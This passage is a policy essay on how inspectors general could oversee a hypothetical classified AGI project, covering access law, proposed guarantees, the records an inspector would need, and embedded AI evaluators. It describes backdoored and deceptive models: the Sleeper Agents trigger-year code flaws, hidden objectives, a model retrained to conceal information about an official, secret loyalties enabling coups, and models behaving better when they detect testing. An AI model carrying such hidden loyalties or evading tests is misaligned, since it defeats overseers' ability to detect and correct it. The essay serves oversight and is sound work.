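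Dismissing an inspector general does not necessarily stop the office's work. Steven Stebbins was only the acting IG when he signed the Signal report, which made findings against the Secretary. But an acting IG has less job security than a confirmed one, and some may be slower to dispute a refusal of access. Platte Moring, who later became the department's IG, was a deputy general counsel in the Secretary's office from 2019 to 2021, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General. That experience could help him get records from the department's lawyers, or it could make him more sympathetic to their objections.

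The administration also withheld funding from the IGs' council in 2025. An OMB spokesman said that IGs had become corrupt and partisan. OMB released part of the money that November after Republican senators Susan Collins and Charles Grassley objected. The council does not request agency records itself, but it trains IG staff, sets their professional standards and recommends candidates for IG posts. It also runs Oversight.gov, which publishes IG reports and hosts whistleblower hotlines, according to the *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act* (2026) from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington.

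Criticism of how the council handles complaints against IGs has better support than the charge of corruption. Its Integrity Committee reviews complaints against IGs and their senior staff. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (June 2026) found that the committee received 16,245 complaints between fiscal year 2021 and the first half of fiscal year 2025. These led to 460 cases for review and 15 completed investigation reports. Many reviews were late and lacked required documentation. The shortest investigation took 427 days, against a legal deadline of 150, according to The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*. The funding hold could not have caused these delays, because it began after the period GAO studied. The administration can fairly cite them to argue that IGs need better supervision, but they don't justify having fewer IGs.

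In the broadest measure of the losses, the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, calculated in July 2026 that the average Cabinet department's IG office had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The smaller staffs probably explain part of the fall in reports. A change in priorities may explain some of it too, since IGs said that summer that they were trying to put preventing fraud ahead of responding to it.

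An average for the Cabinet is of little use in assessing access to secret programs, because it does not show how many of the people who left had been read in to one. Staff who had been read in would be especially hard to replace, because an office that loses its last member with access to a special access program needs an outside sponsor before it can send anyone new.

The evidence that agencies refused to hand over records comes from the Signal review, Cuffari's list of refusals at Homeland Security and, for GAO, the DOGE audits, not from these losses. But the losses can hide refusals, because an understaffed office makes fewer requests and drops more of them, which leaves fewer refusals to report to Congress. If IGs report fewer refusals in the next few years, agencies may have become more cooperative, or IGs may have asked for less.

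## What access the inspector of a secret AGI project would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. An IG overseeing a secret government project to build one would need to examine the model itself as well as the usual contracts, invoices and test reports. The model, the project's main product, would be a very large file of numbers that determines how the system behaves. Staff could copy or retrain it in days, and no document would fully describe what it does.

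### What the government has announced

The US government has not announced a classified AGI project, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because people inside an unacknowledged SAP are not allowed to confirm it. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The Genesis Mission is a large, public federal AI program that aims to speed up scientific research. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). A classified project could use the same partners, but there is no public evidence that one does.

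In early October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work and its dealings with AI companies. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) names four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. They report to the President and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that its members will include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump did not mention building models as part of the Force's role.

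On September 29 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Gulf News reported that the new term keeps the old legal definition for now, so a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. An oversight law that applied only once a project had reached AGI would lead to years of argument about whether it had. Congress could avoid this by covering any secret program that trains models with more than a set amount of computing power.

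Commentators disagree about whether the government should control advanced AI at all. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the government should take out of private hands. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) criticizes Republicans for giving the government stakes in private companies. Such a stake would not by itself make a company's files agency records, so it would do little to help an IG.

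### Proposals for oversight

Most published proposals concern private AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, comes closer to describing a government project. It examines how a small group could seize power with AI systems secretly loyal to it. It recommends auditing models for such loyalties and sharing more information about what models can do and how developers use computing power.

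In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and assess training as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

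Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has argued that this access must begin early. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The argument is even stronger for a secret project, which might never release a model.

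Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer. It warns that they may achieve little if they lack enough access and resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, outlined what outside investigators should find out after a model acts against human intent, and what access they might need.

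Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. That is a good reason to distrust an inspector's overall verdict that a model is safe. An IG could still answer narrower questions, such as who approved a training run or whether staff had tested the version now in use.

### A hypothetical project under present law

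Suppose the Defense Department pays for an AGI project and runs it as a waived SAP, which only a few members of Congress know about. The CIA supplies intelligence for training and uses the models inside its own compartment. The Energy Department trains the models on a supercomputer at a national laboratory. A private AI company provides its best model and several hundred researchers under a Defense Department contract.

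An engineer at the company tells the Defense Department's IG that someone has retrained the model to hide unfavorable information about a senior official. An auditor investigates whether this is true and who ordered the retraining.

| Inspector | Evidence that the inspector has a right to see | Who could stop the inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department's IG | The contract, progress reports and any model versions the department holds; the company's files, by subpoena | SAP officials, by not reading in the auditors; the Secretary of Defense, by prohibiting the audit, the subpoena or access to one file |
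| CIA's IG | Records of the intelligence that the CIA supplied and of how its staff used the models | The CIA director, by prohibiting the inquiry |
| Energy Department's IG | The department's records of training runs, computing time and work at the national laboratory | The Secretary of Energy, by withholding certain kinds of information, although the audit could continue |
| Intelligence community's IG | The CIA's files and those of other intelligence agencies, if the project falls within the Director of National Intelligence's authority | The Director of National Intelligence, by prohibiting the review |

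The engineer has alleged a single act, but the evidence could be in three agencies. The Defense Department may have the order, the Energy Department may have the training run's log, and the CIA may have the conversations in which the model left things out. Each IG would have to request the other agencies' records under the weaker rule. An auditor with access to the Defense Department's SAP would still need separate access to the CIA's compartment.

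The inspector's best tool is probably a subpoena to the company, which may have the model, the training code and the messages between researchers. She can also compel the company's employees to testify, which she cannot do with federal employees. The law gives her more power at the company than at the CIA or the Energy Department, but the Secretary of Defense can still block the subpoena.

Nuclear secrecy would affect only part of the project. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. A general-purpose model falls outside this definition. If the project trained one on weapon designs, however, the Energy Department could treat the training data as Restricted Data, and perhaps the model too, since it might reproduce the designs. Inspectors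 would then need clearance for nuclear secrets, and the Secretary of Energy could withhold the material from the department's IG. The project could limit these restrictions by training a separate version for nuclear work. But the Secretary can also withhold intelligence, which would include the CIA's training data even if it did not concern weapons.

The intelligence community's IG has the widest view, but the Director of National Intelligence can stop that IG's reviews and also leads the Super Intelligence Force. If the Force coordinated the project, the Director could halt an inquiry into work that he had helped direct.

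If the order came from the White House, the auditor might find only the copy that reached an agency, because no IG covers the President's own staff. GAO could sue for some of the project's records, but the President could block suits over much of the project by designating that work as foreign intelligence.

### Six guarantees

The following guarantees are inferences from how officials have kept IGs out of other programs. None of the proposals above sets them out for a classified project.

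1. Officials notify the inspector of every compartment on the day they create it. The CIA's IG heard about the agency's interrogation program only after interrogators had waterboarded a prisoner. Congress could bar spending on a compartment until the inspector confirms receiving the notice.
2. The project reads in a small group of the inspector's staff before its work starts. Replacements get access automatically once they pass a security check, so that the office never has to find a sponsor inside the program.
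3. One inspector has rights across every agency and contractor. The contracts require companies to admit the inspector's staff, which makes a subpoena unnecessary in most cases.
4. An official who refuses access does so in writing within five workdays, with a copy to Congress. If the deadline passes without a refusal, the inspector gets access.
5. Employees can complain to the inspector through a channel that the project does not run. They may do so without telling a supervisor or security officer, before or afterward.
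6. The inspector chooses the evidence. Project staff may point out what is especially sensitive, but they may not select the files, as the FBI did when it screened records for the Justice Department's IG.

The fourth guarantee would make the most difference, because officials have usually kept IGs out by attaching conditions or not answering. A dispute can take 30 workdays to reach the Secretary of Defense, and in that time an AI project could retrain its model several times and delete the earlier versions. The inspector should also be able to order the project to preserve files during a dispute. Five workdays is a judgment, and ten might work if the preservation order took effect immediately.

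In 2008 Congress created a special inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, who audited spending by the Defense Department, the State Department and the Agency for International Development. A single inspector working across agencies would also suit an AGI project, but Congress would need to limit who could block the inspector's access. Otherwise the heads of Defense, Energy, the CIA and national intelligence would each keep their power to do so. Congress could leave that power to one of them, or to the President alone, and make each use of it expire unless that person renewed it in writing.

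### What "records" must include

IGs' right of access covers "documents, papers, recommendations, or other materials" available to the agency. A model stored on the agency's computers fits the last phrase fairly well. But a right to the file does not clearly include the use of the specialized chips and software needed to run it, and a company could keep the file on its own machines and let the agency only send questions to it. A statute for an AGI project should therefore list what the inspector gets:

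| Material | What it would let the inspector check |
| --- | --- |
| Model versions and their weights (the numbers that determine behavior) | Whether the version in use is the version that staff tested |
| Training and evaluation data | Whether someone added examples that teach a hidden aim, or trained the model on the answers to its own tests |
| Logs of internal use | Who used the model, for what, and how it responded |
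| Computing allocations | Whether the project ran training that it did not report |
| Instructions given to models | Whether a standing instruction favors someone or orders the model to conceal something |
| Computers, software and staff time for independent tests | Whether the project's own results hold up |

Some of these checks are simple. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file of model weights, and changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint. If the model in use has a different fingerprint from the model that passed its tests, someone has changed or replaced the model, though the fingerprint does not show what effect this has.

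Computing records, by contrast, are better for finding large training runs than small ones. Suppose the project has 20,000 chips that run for 30 days, or 600,000 chip-days, and its reports account for 540,000. The missing 60,000 chip-days could run 2,000 chips all month, which would give the inspector good reason to suspect a large unreported training run. But retraining a model on 64 chips for two days would use only 128 chip-days, about 0.02% of the total. The audit would probably miss that, though comparing fingerprints might catch it.

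Specialists who examine AI companies ask for similar material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI plans to let METR query intermediate versions of a model from its largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward). METR would also see records of the model's behavior and of what the company's monitors flagged. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. She added that testers who ignore the software around a model can misjudge it, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An inspector of the hypothetical project would have to test the model inside the CIA's own tools, where the engineer says it misleads people.

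### Why documents would not reveal a hidden loyalty

A model learns from examples and rewards, and what it learns is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Someone who wanted the model to protect a particular official could secretly add a few thousand examples to a training set of many millions. The approval memo, the test plan and the safety report might all be honest and still not mention this, because the people who wrote them would not know about it.

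*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed how hard such a change can be to detect. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and testers who never gave the year as 2024 would have missed it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, comes close to testing different levels of access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Four teams is a small sample, and the researchers had left many clues in the training data, more than a careful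 insider would. But even the team that failed could question the model, which an IG with only documents could not do.

Access to the weights and training data would not let the inspector rule out a hidden loyalty either. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which is one reason the inspector also needs logs of real use. Cotra makes a related point that companies' published safety tests may show only that the models learned in training to do well on them. The inspector could prove that a hidden loyalty exists by finding one, but after an unsuccessful search could report only how thoroughly the team had looked.

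### What METR and OpenAI's assessors can see

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These arrangements show what technical inspectors receive when a private company voluntarily cooperates.

The Apollo column below draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The Transluce column draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) provides for the delays.

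| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Internal tools, on company equipment in company offices | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests with a handful of models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
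| Delay | METR published its first assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR has the broadest access of the three. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more. Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

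Two of OpenAI's conditions would severely limit an inspector of a secret government project. Such a project might use its models only internally, in which case Transluce's restriction would cover all of them. The condition on employees' statements would let the project suppress a witness's account by declining to confirm it, unless the inspector found other proof. This matters because an IG's investigation often begins with a witness whose superiors deny the story. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm an account.

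Reviews of Anthropic already show the value of deeper access. For a 2025 review, METR relied partly on employee interviews, written answers and internal documents from Anthropic. As late as October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

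METR saw much more for its next review, and it partly disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

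METR had access to more than it could publish. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

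The public would see even less of an inspector's report on a classified project, so someone with authority has to receive the full report. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a government project, the congressional committees are the natural recipients. If the project is a waived SAP, the law should also name several cleared technical staff who may read the report, because the few members with access may be unable to judge evidence about a model's training.

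### Objections and replies

Model weights are a more tempting target than most secrets because a thief who copies the file gets a working system. Every additional person or computer with access gives the thief another way in, and evaluators are targets themselves. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information but counts both incidents as near misses. The inspector should therefore never hold the weights. Staff can run their tests on the project's equipment inside its facility and leave with only their results, much as METR's team works on Anthropic's machines. The project could tamper with its own equipment, however. Fingerprints of the weights and a few computers in the same building that only the inspector controls would make tampering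 harder but not impossible.

Leaks of ordinary information are harder to prevent, because people can carry what they know out of the building. Ten inspectors would add only 1% to the access list of a project with 1,000 people, but they would have access to more compartments than most of those people. One way to limit the risk is to give only two or three inspectors access to every compartment. Outside complaint channels may prevent some leaks, since an engineer who can reach someone with the power to investigate has less reason to call a journalist.

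Officials would also complain about delay. The government's website describes AI as a race that the country intends to win, and answering an inspector's questions takes engineers away from training models. However, none of the six guarantees would let the inspector approve or stop a training run. Work can continue during an inspection, and inspection staff who are already on site and can read the logs need to send fewer requests. The inspector would still use some of the project's resources, especially computing time. Congress could cap the inspector's share of computing time, perhaps at 1% of the total, and require written reasons for using more.

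The constitutional objection is more serious. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker denied a clearance, the Supreme Court wrote that the President's authority over national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress granting it. A President could argue that a law admitting an inspector to a secret project violates that authority. But the Court also observed that judges are reluctant to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that an explicit law would have a better chance in court than the general right of access. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting the President refuse access personally, in writing, and by tying the inspector's access to the project's funding. A President willing to sign the refusal could probably still keep the inspector out, or could dismiss the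 inspector, but a subordinate could no longer block access by ignoring the request.

The last objection is that the inspector might become too close to the project. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people have social ties to the company's, and Anthropic can end its access at will. METR acknowledges strong social ties with AI company employees and shares a research center with some of them. It has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, according to METR. Independent funding doesn't remove those ties, though, and a secret project would make the problem worse, because inspectors could discuss their work with hardly anyone except the people they were inspecting.

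A statute would fix revocable access, but not the other problems. IG offices have lost staff since 2025, and few auditors anywhere can examine a model's weights. The inspector would probably have to hire specialists from groups like METR, and the main alternative employers for such people are the AI companies. Congress could bar these specialists from owning shares in the contractor and from working for it for some years afterward. It could also limit them to two or three years on the project, but each replacement would need months to understand the system and would add another name to the access list.
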